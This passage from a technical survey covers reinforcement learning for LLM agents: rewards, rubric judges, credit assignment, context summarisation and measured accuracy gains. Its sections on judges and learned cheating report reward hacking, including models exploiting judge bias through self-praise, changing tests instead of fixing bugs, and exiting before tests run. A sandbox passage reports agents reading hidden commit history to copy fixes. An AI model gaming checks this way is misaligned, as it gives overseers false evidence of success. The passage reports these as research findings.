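Yao and colleagues also tried rewarding the way an agent works. They measured 12 habits in the trajectories of an RL-trained model and tested how well each one predicted success. They used the AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen solved task above a randomly chosen unsolved one, so 0.5 is chance. The two best predictors were inspecting something just before finishing (0.632) and avoiding repeated commands (0.631).

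They then adjusted the advantage for each habit. A turn counted as repetitive if its command and its output both overlapped by more than 80% with those of an earlier turn. They subtracted 0.05 from the advantage of every token in such a turn. They also added a bonus to turns that checked the work before finishing.

The penalty reduced repetition and raised the average score on four terminal benchmarks. The bonus made checking more common but did not improve scores. Yao and colleagues conclude that checking goes along with success but does not directly cause it.

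The definition of checking may explain much of this. An attempt counted as checked only if the agent inspected something within the last three commands before declaring the task done. An agent that ran out of turns never declared the task done, so its attempt counted as unchecked and also failed. The measure of checking therefore partly reflected whether the agent finished. Any read-only command counted as inspection, so an agent could earn the bonus by listing a directory.

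Repetition has a more direct effect, because every repeated turn uses up one of the 16 an agent had in training. The penalty also applies after the group comparison, so it can correct an agent even when all eight attempts fail and their advantages would otherwise be zero. The two habits predicted success equally well, and only a training run with each one showed which was worth rewarding.

A bonus may not be needed to encourage checking. In the office-task study, Mehta and colleagues did not reward testing, yet the share of coding runs that included a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The model had also trained on a stronger model's demonstrations, so RL may not have caused the increase.

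### When a model is the judge

Many tasks have no tests, so developers can instead have a language model judge each attempt against a rubric, a list of criteria. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning*, trained Kimi K2.7 this way on questions about long professional documents. Experts wrote roughly 11 criteria per task, and GPT-5.4 Mini judged the answers. Each criterion was worth 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3, depending on its importance, and certain mistakes lowered the score, though not below zero. An answer that met criteria worth 1.0 and 0.3, missed one worth 0.6 and made none of these mistakes would score 1.3/1.9, or 0.68.

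The share of held-out questions on which the model met every criterion rose from 13.0% to 24.5% in the first RL round. The effect on agentic work was much less clear. On 220 office tasks that required tools, the average rubric score was 0.571 for the original model and 0.742 after a preparatory round that used no rubric reward. In that round, the model learned to match the predictions it made when it could also read feedback on an earlier attempt. The average then fell to 0.703 after the first RL round and recovered to 0.746 after the second. GPT-5.4 Mini also judged these office tasks, so the scores would also have risen if the model had learned what that judge scores highly.

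In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that a judge can substitute for tests. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated world of nine apps. AppWorld has unit tests, so they could compare the two kinds of reward. For each task, GPT-5.4 read the instruction and the attempts and wrote a rubric. The system then dropped every criterion that no attempt had failed. An attempt with $p$ passes and $f$ failures on the remaining criteria earned $(p-f)/(p+f)$, so six passes and two failures gave 0.5.

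The judge also named the steps that decided each criterion, and the method used these citations to spread an attempt's advantage unevenly across its steps. When the advantage was positive, most of the credit went to steps cited for passes, and when it was negative, most of the blame went to steps cited for failures. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Training reward | AppWorld, standard test | AppWorld, unseen apps | Banking customer service |
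|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| Pass/fail on unit tests | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| Full method | 85.3 | 61.5 | 20.4 |
| Full method, with the model judging itself | 81.1 | 61.0 | 21.1 |

The judged rewards did at least as well as the unit tests in every column. The full method's five-point lead on the standard test shrank to under two points on unseen apps, and the banking benchmark has only 97 tasks. Part of the lead may come from groups in which every attempt gets the same test result, since a rubric can still rank six attempts that all pass. *TRCA* (2026) combines both kinds of reward by adding step-level rubric credit to the ordinary task reward.

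A judge's scores can also be biased in ways that a model learns to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added such a bias on purpose. They trained Qwen3-4B to write single answers, with a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer showed a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. In six of eight set-ups, the model learned to collect the bonus, and its total score kept rising while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell.

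On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, rubric training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus for self-praise and lowered it to 36.1 with one. The cheating began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, and tended to begin earlier when the rewarded feature already appeared often in good answers. Developers don't know in advance which features their own judge favors, so they can have people or a different judge score a sample of attempts throughout training and watch for a growing gap between those scores and their own judge's.

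### Choosing a reward and testing it

*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends a pass/fail reward when the model already succeeds sometimes. It recommends a graded reward when every attempt starts at zero, or when a program can measure how close an attempt came, provided the measure is protected against gaming. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, advises making the reward only as fine-grained as trustworthy feedback allows. That fits the failures above, since hidden tests of the final result are usually easier to trust than a score for half a trajectory. The trial runs that help a developer choose a starting point also give an estimate of $q$, which the developer can put into the silent-group formula to calculate how much a pass/fail reward would waste.

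*What Broke & Why* also recommends testing the reward by hand on good, bad and near-miss cases before training, because a faulty reward produces the same loss curve as a model that fails to learn. For an agent, useful cases include a complete solution, a complete solution that breaks an existing test, one that stops halfway, and an attempt that makes several tool calls and achieves nothing. The last case would score up to 0.40 under the office-task reward, and a developer could decide before training whether that is acceptable.

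### Whether learned cheating spreads

According to *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, OpenAI's o3-mini learned during agentic coding training to change the tests instead of fixing the bugs. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on its production coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated situations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

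Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this with four open models. They trained the models on programming problems whose graders had three known loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat in most of these runs. In another, the prompt did not mention the loopholes, but the models had been trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing them. The two Olmo models learned to cheat, but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

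Other misbehaviour followed much less consistently. The team gave each model six tests of misaligned conduct. In the version with documents alone, the worst run misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average, mostly because of one test about framing a colleague, where the rate was 65%. It averaged about 2.4% on the other five. Even the same model trained without loopholes drifted slightly towards misbehaviour. When the team combined the documents with the prompt, misbehaviour rose significantly in three models and fell significantly in the largest, GPT-OSS-120B.

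One possible defence is to teach the model that cheating in training is harmless, so that it does not associate cheating with being malicious. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B by first training the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct. The model then went through RL on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, where it could earn reward by exiting before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs. The documents did not prevent the wider misalignment. Both studies used self-contained coding problems, so it is unclear how far cheating learned on long agentic tasks would spread.

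## Handling very long trajectories

Successful attempts at the office tasks that Mehta and colleagues used for training took 30 to 40 turns and 80,000 to 100,000 tokens. At that length, a single score for the whole attempt gives little information about which tokens mattered. The history can also exceed the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Attempts also end at such different times that GPUs sit idle waiting for the slowest.

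### Crediting the right steps

Suppose that running the tests before submitting raises the chance of passing from 20% to 30%, and that four of eight attempts at a task run them. With GRPO's advantages, the update encourages this habit only if those four attempts include more passes than the other four, which happens 47% of the time. The passes split evenly 31% of the time, in which case the update has no net effect on the habit, and the update discourages it the remaining 22% of the time. A long attempt's single score also combines the effects of many habits.

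A value model, which PPO trains and GRPO does without, can narrow the credit down. Its prediction of the outcome changes as the attempt goes on, and training credits each token with the changes that follow it. If the prediction falls from 0.5 to 0.2 after the agent deletes a file it needs, the command that deleted the file loses credit, even if the agent later recovers. The standard calculation is generalized advantage estimation:

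$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{\ell \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^{\ell}\, \delta_{t+\ell}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the history before token $t$, $V$ is the prediction, and $r_t$ is the reward, which is zero until the end. The discount $\gamma$ can be 1, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly later changes lose weight. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a change 100 tokens later keeps only 0.6% of its weight, so the outcome would affect the training of early turns almost entirely through the value model's predictions. For long attempts, some teams therefore set $\lambda = 1 - 1/(1.5\,l)$, where $l$ is the length in tokens. In an attempt of 100,000 tokens, the final change keeps about half its weight at the first token.

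Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with a value model. Their calculation skips tool output, so the last token of one action gets credit based on the value model's estimate at the start of the next. The model scored 29.8% on SWE-bench Verified, against 27.0% with GRPO and 23.0% before RL. Their method also makes one attempt per task instead of eight, so the value model may not account for the whole difference.

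The gain depends on a good value model. When Hou and colleagues replaced theirs with a running average of recent rewards, the score on the AIME 2025 maths contest fell from 97.3 to 79.8. They pretrained the value model on a large amount of data, and *Li²SAO* (2026) notes that neither the model nor its pipeline is public.

Other methods assign credit by turn. *VETTA* (2026) gives an example from ALFWorld in which the agent successfully looks at a book under a desk lamp. Walking to the desk earned an advantage of 1.49, picking up the book 2.35 and switching on the lamp 1.88, whereas GRPO would have given all three the same value. The method then makes smaller adjustments to the credit for the words within each turn. On maths problems, Hou and colleagues got better results from a value model that made a prediction for every token (89.8 on AIME 2025) than from one that made a prediction for every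 turn (85.8 or 87.3, depending on how they computed it), though finer credit is not always easier to learn.

If the environment can measure progress, the developer can also give rewards during the attempt. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025), a NeurIPS workshop study, compared rewards of different density in text-based environments. It used PPO, which has a value model, and RLOO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the others.

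| Algorithm | Reward only at the end | Some rewards along the way | Densest rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 41% | 29% | 58% |
| RLOO | 35% | 55% | 55% |

The densest rewards helped both algorithms. The intermediate setting hurt PPO but helped RLOO as much as the densest setting did. A reward schedule that works with one algorithm may therefore not work with another. Text games also make progress easy to measure, but most codebases have no check for whether a search was useful.

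The best-known result without a value model comes from AppWorld, the simulated world of nine apps. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) introduced LOOP, which uses RLOO's comparison in PPO's clipped objective. If 2 of 10 attempts pass, each pass gets $1 - 1/9 = +0.89$ and each failure gets $0 - 2/9 = -0.22$. A 32-billion-parameter agent trained with LOOP beat OpenAI's much larger o1 by 9 percentage points. The behaviors it learned included consulting the apps' documentation and recovering from setbacks.

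LOOP rewarded the share of tests passed and left out the hardest tasks because they seemed to harm training. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore More, Drift Less* that those tasks only lacked signal. By the silent-group formula in the previous section, eight attempts at a task with a 5% pass rate give no signal 66% of the time. With 32 attempts, that falls to 19%. The team kept the hard tasks, enlarged the groups and used a plain pass/fail reward. Their Qwen3-14B agent completed 86.9% of AppWorld's standard test tasks and led the public leaderboard in February 2026. The same approach raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 16.6 points.

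The leaderboard entries differ in model and harness, and Pu and colleagues gave their agent more room to work at test time than in training, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of the reward. Still, their result makes it hard to argue that attempts with dozens of turns require dense rewards. A developer who can run four times as many attempts per task may do as well with pass/fail rewards.

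### Keeping the history within the window

An agent's harness normally resends the whole history at every turn, so the total text the model processes grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. *ReFold* (Su, Tian et al., 2026) cites an analysis of GitHub Copilot in which 7.8% of sessions exceeded their context window, and those sessions used 44.2% of the tokens.

Developers can raise the token limit in stages, as Golubev and colleagues did (65,000, then 131,000 tokens), or shrink the history, as Mehta and colleagues did in their office-task study. Their harness moved very large tool results, such as whole spreadsheets, into files that the agent could search, which saved space but took extra turns. It also kept only the model's latest reasoning and condensed runs of failed tool calls once the agent had corrected them.

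Su and colleagues tested how well such methods work without training, using six strategies on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a budget of 16,000 tokens. Hiding old tool output was not enough, because the prompt and the agent's own commands and reasoning still took up about two thirds of the budget. The five strategies that did not summarize exceeded the budget in 38% to 86% of sessions. Having the model summarize its history kept every session within the budget, but it took a median of four extra model calls per task, at about 38 seconds each. The agent also could not recover what the summaries left out.

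The ReFold method needs no training or extra model calls. The harness stores the full history and shows the model a shorter version. It replaces repeated output with a pointer to the first copy, and it folds steps the agent has marked as finished into a one-line note. The agent can restore any of them with a command. On five benchmarks, with two Qwen3.6 models, ReFold cut token use by up to 60% without lowering success rates. It also avoided up to 92% of the summaries that a tight budget would otherwise have required.

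The alternative is to train the model to write better summaries. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) first showed in *CompactionRL* how much a summary matters. They ran GLM-4.7-Flash on a sample of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. The score was 55.5% with summaries from Qwen3.5-27B, 50.5% with GLM-4.7-Flash's own, and 49.0% with those from Qwen3-30B-A3B.

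In their training, the harness prompts the agent for a summary when fewer than 10,240 tokens of the context window remain. The summary is supposed to include the original goal, and the agent continues from the summary and its last two turns. The agent can summarize up to three times per attempt. The summary's tokens receive the same final reward as the agent's other tokens, so the model learns to write summaries that lead to solved tasks. All the models in the table below could summarize when tested.

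| Training | GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench Verified | GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| RL without summaries | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| RL with summaries, but no training on their tokens | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| RL with training on the summaries too | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

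Ordinary RL made GLM-4.7-Flash slightly worse at working from summaries, although it raised the model's score without them from 47.3% to 52.5%. On SWE-bench Verified, most of the gain came from training the model to continue after a summary. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the gain came only with training on the summaries themselves, though the differences there amount to only four to seven of 89 tasks.

Summaries complicate credit assignment because they split an attempt into segments. Copying the final reward to the end of each segment makes early work look much closer to the outcome than it was. Li and colleagues therefore multiply a segment's advantages by $(\gamma\lambda)^{N}$, where $N$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in later segments. Without this correction, GLM-4.5-Air scored 63.0% instead of 66.4%. It scored 60.0% when they averaged the loss by segment instead of by token, which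 gives too much weight to the tokens in summaries because summaries are far shorter than the other segments. The finished method was used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

The final reward is still a noisy signal for a summary, since many later actions also affect the outcome. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) adds a more direct signal. After each summary, it compares the probabilities the model gives its next actions with those it would give if it could still see the full history. It rewards summaries that change these probabilities little, and also trains the later actions towards the full-history probabilities. With a 32,000-token window, Qwen3.5-4B scored 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified after ordinary GRPO and 51.1% after RECAP. Adding only one of these two changes gave about 47% or 48%.

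Training the same model with GRPO and a 128,000-token window, without summaries, gave 55.5%. In contrast, Li and colleagues found that GLM-4.5-Air scored 66.4% with trained summaries and an 80,000-token window, and 64.0% when trained and tested with 160,000 tokens. The models and training methods differ, but a 32,000-token window also forces a coding agent to summarize much more often than an 80,000-token one. Trained summaries probably replace a long window best when the agent needs only one or two.

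In both of these studies, the harness decides when to summarize. *AutoCompact* (2026) trains the agent to decide, by giving it a command to use whenever it finishes a stage of the work. Training starts with corrected demonstrations and continues with RL on the final result. But even well-timed summaries may not be enough over very long runs. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), a coding assistant ran for tens of hours. With summaries alone, it became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Restarting the session every hour helped, with the agent updating its memory files before each restart.

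### Sampling and updating at different speeds

In the Nebius run, training waited for the slowest attempt in each round. Cao and colleagues built SkyRL to run long attempts asynchronously. Later systems also sample and update at the same time, with the trainer using attempts as they arrive. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on an earlier model in the GLM series, gives severe GPU idle time as the reason for this change.

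When training continues while agents work, the model learns from slightly outdated attempts. If the trainer produces a new version every ten minutes and the sampler adopts it at once, an agent that works for an hour writes its last turn with a model about six versions newer than the one that wrote its first. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes this lag from the lag that builds up while a finished attempt waits for the trainer.

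Group methods such as GRPO lengthen the wait, because no attempt can enter training until the whole group has finished. If attempt durations are exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 minutes, the slowest of eight takes about 82 minutes on average. Hou and colleagues avoid this wait by making one attempt at each task and using the value model instead of the group average.

They also limit the harm from outdated tokens. The sampler records each token's probability as the model writes it, and the trainer divides the token's current probability by the recorded one. If the ratio falls outside a set range, the trainer ignores the token. The coding run used a range of 0.2 to 4, so the trainer dropped only tokens whose probability had changed greatly. In their tests, GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates without this filter but trained stably with it.

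*AsyncWebRL* (2026) addresses a related problem, that clipping a single ratio can block learning just because an attempt is old. The ratio combines the changes since the agent wrote the token with those the current update is making. The method corrects for age separately and clips only the current change.

Discarding old attempts is simpler, but it wastes the data that took the most compute to generate. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that judges an attempt by the share of its tokens that are recent enough, instead of rejecting it for one old token. The report also warns that short attempts finish first, so the earliest batches contain too many of them, and the model could learn a false link between length and reward.

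*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to reproduce research papers, which can take about 12 hours, and stopped every attempt after a fixed time. Most attempts then ended together, which overloaded the model that graded them and left the sampling machines idle. *KLong* therefore started the next round of attempts while grading continued, and carried unfinished attempts over into the following round.

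### Whether training on short tasks is enough

KLong also tests whether an agent has to practise on long tasks. It started with a 106-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on general knowledge, coding, maths and search. On PaperBench, a set of 20 papers to reproduce, this model worked for an average of 115 turns and 1.5 hours and scored 38.6. KLong then fine-tuned it on thousands of long trajectories from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, cut into overlapping pieces that fit the context window. Every piece began with the task and the part where the agent reads the paper. The model now worked for an average of 733 turns and 8.9 hours and scored 55.9. RL with time limits of two, four and then six hours raised the score to 57.3, 58.7 and 62.6.

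The demonstrations thus produced 17 of the 24 points, so KLong is stronger evidence that long demonstrations help than that long RL does. The demonstrations also taught the model how to reproduce papers, so its greater persistence may not explain the whole gain. On other benchmarks, the RL stage raised the number of solved tasks only from 304 to 314 of 500 on SWE-bench Verified and from 7 to 8 of 48 on a hard subset of Terminal-Bench, and both gains are within the noise.

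In Wang and Ammanabrolu's text games, training on short quests improved a model's performance on longer ones, but much less than training on the longer quests directly. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 1% of quests that needed eight steps. After training on four-step quests in smaller worlds, it solved 12%, and after training on the eight-step quests, it solved 59%.

Trajectories also grow long in daily use, because agents often do many separate tasks in one session. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, ran up to 40 SWE-Bench Pro issues from one repository in a row, carrying over the conversation and the agent's own files. It did the same with up to 20 tasks from GAIA2, which tests personal assistants on a simulated smartphone, and compared each result with a fresh run on the same task. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within two points of their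 fresh scores on average, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points.

All three models produced 20% to 60% fewer output tokens in a long session, partly because they reused earlier work. One agent wrote a script that stopped after 130 contacts, then reused it on later tasks. On average, runs that used scripts with a fixed limit like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything.

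All three models scored lower on SWE-Bench Pro with a million-token context window than with a 200,000-token window and summaries. This weakens the assumption behind RECAP that a model acts best when it can see its full history, at least for histories of several hundred thousand tokens.

Froger and colleagues then trained Muse Glimmer-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 9,600 GAIA2-style tasks in four ways. Their main method, Seq-RL, starts from a frozen history of about 100,000 tokens, which the untrained model had produced while failing about three quarters of its tasks. The model continues from there through the next six tasks in eight separate attempts. Each task's reward is 85% its own result and 15% the average result of the tasks after it, so a script that spoils later work lowers the reward. The other three methods leave out the frozen history, the sequence of tasks, or both. The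 table shows SWE-Bench Pro scores, which have margins of error of about three to five points.

| Training | Fresh session for each task | One long session | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 25.6 | −20.2 |
| Single tasks | 46.3 | 24.4 | −21.9 |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6 | 41.3 | −6.3 |
| Six tasks in a row, no earlier history | 47.6 | 36.9 | −10.7 |
| Six tasks after a long history (Seq-RL) | 48.0 | 42.0 | −6.0 |

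None of the training tasks involved software engineering. Fresh-session scores barely differ, so an ordinary benchmark would have missed the effect. RL on single tasks did not improve the model's performance in long sessions. Most of the improvement came from the frozen history alone, and the main effect of adding the sequence of tasks was to cut output tokens by 21% to 41% across the three test sets. The Seq-RL model also kept checking its work late in a session, spending 2.7 turns per task on tests, compared with about 1.1 for the untrained model.

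Training with a frozen history also takes much less compute than training on complete sessions, because the model has to generate only the last six tasks. The evidence comes from one model. It is more mixed for single very long tasks, because the coding model that Mehta, Ritchie and Chen trained also improved on SWE-Marathon, as a later section discusses. But for agents that keep working in one session, training on isolated tasks was clearly not enough.

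Long sessions also magnify faults in the sandbox. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded, a misconfigured container let agents read the repository's hidden commit history. The agents found the developers' fixes there, remembered the exploit, and solved every task from the third onward. The exploit would have earned full reward in RL, but it never appeared when each task started afresh.

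## How far accuracy rises, and what the rise depends on

Training on agentic tasks has added 40 points to a model's accuracy in some well-documented runs and almost nothing in others. These runs all tested the model on tasks like those in its training.

### Five training efforts, before and after

The most useful evidence comes from testing one model on the same benchmark before and after training. DeepSWE-Preview is the simplest case because its developers, Together AI and Agentica, used RL alone. At each of 200 steps, they ran eight attempts at each of 64 tasks. That makes about 100,000 attempts, enough for each of the 4,500 training tasks to come up about three times. The run took six days on 64 H100 GPUs, or about 9,200 GPU-hours. An attempt earned 1 if it passed a selection of the tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise. The developers left out training tasks from the repositories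 in SWE-bench Verified, so RL could not raise the score by familiarizing the model with those codebases.

*AGENTRL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used RL without demonstrations to train Qwen2.5 models on five environments at once: ALFWorld, WebShop, and tasks involving databases, knowledge graphs and an operating system. *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to enter past competitions on Kaggle, where people compete to build the best machine-learning model for a problem. It fine-tuned the model on demonstrations, then used RL with a reward after every experiment the agent ran. The reward ranged from −1 for a crash that the agent caused to about 2 for a result worth a gold medal.

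The table adds RIVER's 8-billion-parameter model and two stages of Rufus-Air.

| Model | Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview, 32 billion parameters | 200 RL steps on 4,500 repository tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 23% | 42% |
| RIVER-8B | 78,000 demonstrations | Average of four terminal benchmarks | 5.7 | 12.5 |
| RIVER-8B, continued | RL on about 3,500 audited tasks | The same four | 12.5 | 19.4 |
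| Rufus-Air, 106 billion | General-agent RL stage | Tau2-Retail, simulated customer service | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Rufus-Air, continued | RL on about 4,000 terminal and repository tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Rufus-Air, same stage | The same tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 38.8 | 40.2 |
| AgentRL, 14 billion | RL on five environments | Average of the same five | 27.2 | 67.7 |
| AgentRL, 32 billion | RL on five environments | Average of the same five | 37.2 | 70.4 |
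| MLExpert, 35 billion | Demonstrations, then RL on Kaggle tasks | Medal rate on MLE-Bench Lite, 22 competitions | 37.9 | 72.7 |

The largest gain came where the training and test tasks were most alike. AgentRL's test tasks came from the environments the model had trained in, while DeepSWE-Preview was tested on new repositories. The MLExpert gain depends partly on the harness. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, the medal rate rose from 42.4% to 69.7%, a gain of 27 points instead of 35. About a fifth of the 35-point gain may therefore come from learning to work in one particular harness.

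Rufus-Air's coding gains are too small to be sure of. At this level of accuracy, one run on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified has a standard error of about two points, and the finished model, after two more training stages, again scored 65.6%. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is about one more task solved out of 89.

### Three ways to measure a gain

If accuracy rises from $p$ to $q$, the gain in points is $q-p$. The share of failures that training removed is $(q-p)/(1-p)$, and the relative gain is $(q-p)/p$. These measures can rank the same results in different orders.

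| Result | Points gained | Failures removed | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRL, 14 billion | 40.5 | 56% | 149% |
| MLExpert | 34.8 | 56% | 92% |
| AgentRL, 32 billion | 33.2 | 53% | 89% |
| DeepSWE-Preview | 19 | 25% | 83% |
| RIVER-8B, demonstrations and RL | 13.7 | 15% | 240% |
| Rufus-Air on Tau2-Retail | 9.8 | 38% | 13% |
| RIVER-8B, RL only | 6.9 | 8% | 55% |
| Rufus-Air on SWE-bench Verified | 2.2 | 6% | 3% |

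RIVER-8B has the largest relative gain of the eight, but it still fails about four tasks in five. Because its starting score is so low, a small change in that score would change the relative gain a lot. If the untrained model had scored 7.7 instead of 5.7, the gain would have been 152% instead of 240%.

The best measure of an accuracy gain depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If a user can easily check results and try again, the relative gain matters most. At 23% accuracy, an agent needs about 4.3 attempts per solved task, and at 42% it needs about 2.4. If a person has to repair every failure, the share of failures removed matters more. By that measure the Tau2-Retail result is substantial, because failures fell from 26 to 16 per hundred tasks.

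Faulty graders distort the share of failures that training removes, because training can't legitimately fix a failure caused by the grader. OpenAI's audit implies that at least about 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified have faulty graders. A model that solves two thirds of the benchmark probably has fewer fixable failures than its score suggests.

### Starting accuracy

A low starting score leaves more room for improvement, but it does not determine how much a model improves with training. The 14-billion-parameter AgentRL model rose from 8.7% to 91.5% on ALFWorld, while the same training raised its score on the operating-system tasks from 26.0% to 43.6%. Rufus-Air gained almost ten points on Tau2-Retail, where it started at 74%, but only 1.4 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it started at 39%.

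Some low scores come from formatting errors, which are easy to fix. Zhang and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model could not write valid tool calls in ALFWorld without a worked example in its prompt. Training can correct such errors, as in the Nebius run, and raise the score even if the agent plans no better than before. On Tau2-Retail, about two thirds of the stage's gain only brought the model level with the official release built on the same base model, which scores 80.7% according to *Rufus-Air*.

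*What Broke & Why* describes RL, at least in small runs, as reinforcing successes the starting model can already produce. Once training has reinforced nearly all of them, accuracy levels off, and changing the settings mostly adds noise. On this account, the model's success rate on its training tasks is the important number, and it can differ greatly from the model's benchmark score.

Together AI's failed experiments fit that account. RL on SWE-smith and SWE-Gym improved the same Qwen3-32B model only slightly, and the model often failed every attempt at a task. RL on R2E-Gym worked, which the team attributes to a range of difficulty that let the model move on to harder problems. The team also ran RL on four versions of the model it had first fine-tuned on Claude's demonstrations, and none had improved after 100 iterations. RL on SWE-smith did help a newer Qwen model in the earlier comparison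 of task collections, so a collection that is too hard for one model can suit another.

Final accuracy also depends on what the model learned before RL. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush reports that the coding company Cursor continued pretraining the open model Kimi K2.5 on code-heavy text, then ran large-scale RL. Lower pretraining loss led to better performance after RL. A model that starts out stronger can therefore reach a higher final score, even if it has fewer points left to gain.

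### Task difficulty and order

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested whether a model has to practise on hard tasks to get better at them. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five simulated environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (a crafting game based on Minecraft) and BabyAI (a grid world). They divided the tasks in each environment into easy and hard by how often the 7-billion-parameter model solved them before training. The table shows that model's accuracy on the hard test tasks.

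| Environment | Before RL | After RL on easy tasks only | After RL on hard tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |

On WebShop, training on easy tasks alone added 60.1 points on the hard ones, which is 94% of the gain from training on hard tasks directly. The proportion was about the same in ALFWorld and BabyAI, but only 76% in TextCraft and 64% in SearchQA. In the first three environments, many hard tasks were probably hard because the model didn't yet know how the environment worked, which it could learn from easy tasks. Easy tasks helped less in SearchQA, where answering a difficult question takes more than knowing how to operate the search tool.

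Training only on hard tasks gave a higher overall score than training only on easy ones in four of the five environments for the 7-billion-parameter model, but in two of the five for the 3-billion-parameter model. The smaller model probably fails every attempt at more of the hard tasks.

Xi and colleagues also compared training on easy tasks and then hard ones with training on a mixture. The easy-first order had the higher overall score in seven of ten comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.9 points. It scored 1.3 to 3.5 points lower in the other three, which were SearchQA for both models and WebShop for the larger one. Its average advantage over the ten comparisons was only about 0.6 points. Easy-first also beat hard-first in nine of ten comparisons. These results support starting with the easy tasks when training in stages, but they give little reason to prefer stages to a mixture.

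Accuracy also tends to rise less in harder environments. In the text games that Wang and Ammanabrolu used, PPO raised accuracy by a relative 88% in the base environment and 51% in the most complex one.

### Model size

RL can make a small model much better than a large one without that training on the kind of task the small model was trained on. On AgentRL's five environments, the trained model with 3 billion parameters averaged 60.0%. Without this training, Qwen2.5-72B averaged 40.8% and GPT-5 averaged 52.2%.

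Among the trained models, size mattered much more in some environments than in others:

| Trained model | ALFWorld | Knowledge graphs | Five-environment average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 92.4 | 55.0 | 60.0 |
| 7 billion | 91.5 | 57.8 | 62.0 |
| 14 billion | 91.5 | 72.8 | 67.7 |
| 32 billion | 94.5 | 77.0 | 70.4 |

ALFWorld is a small, regular environment, and even the smallest model nearly mastered it. Xi and colleagues found the same pattern on WebShop, where RL on all the tasks raised their two models from 15.3% and 28.6% to 87.9% and 86.5%. In such environments, small models gain more points mainly because they start lower. The knowledge-graph results suggest that larger models keep an advantage on tasks that need more knowledge or reasoning.

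Larger models also seem to gain more from additional data. *SWE-Dev* (2025) reports that extra demonstrations helped its 32-billion-parameter model more than its 7-billion-parameter one.

### Number and variety of tasks

In software engineering, using more tasks from the same kind of source has had little effect on accuracy. *SWE-growth* (2026) describes a self-play method in which one model generates new repair problems from a set of source tasks and another learns to solve them. With 101, 400 and 1,000 source tasks, the trained model scored 32.0%, 32.6% and 33.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. The 1.3-point gain from ten times as many source tasks is smaller than the sampling error of a single run on the benchmark's 731 public tasks. With the larger sets, though, accuracy took more rounds of training to level off.

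Adding demonstrations also brings diminishing returns. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026), increasing the number from 4,000 to 150,000 raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42.1% to 49.1%, about 1.3 points per doubling.

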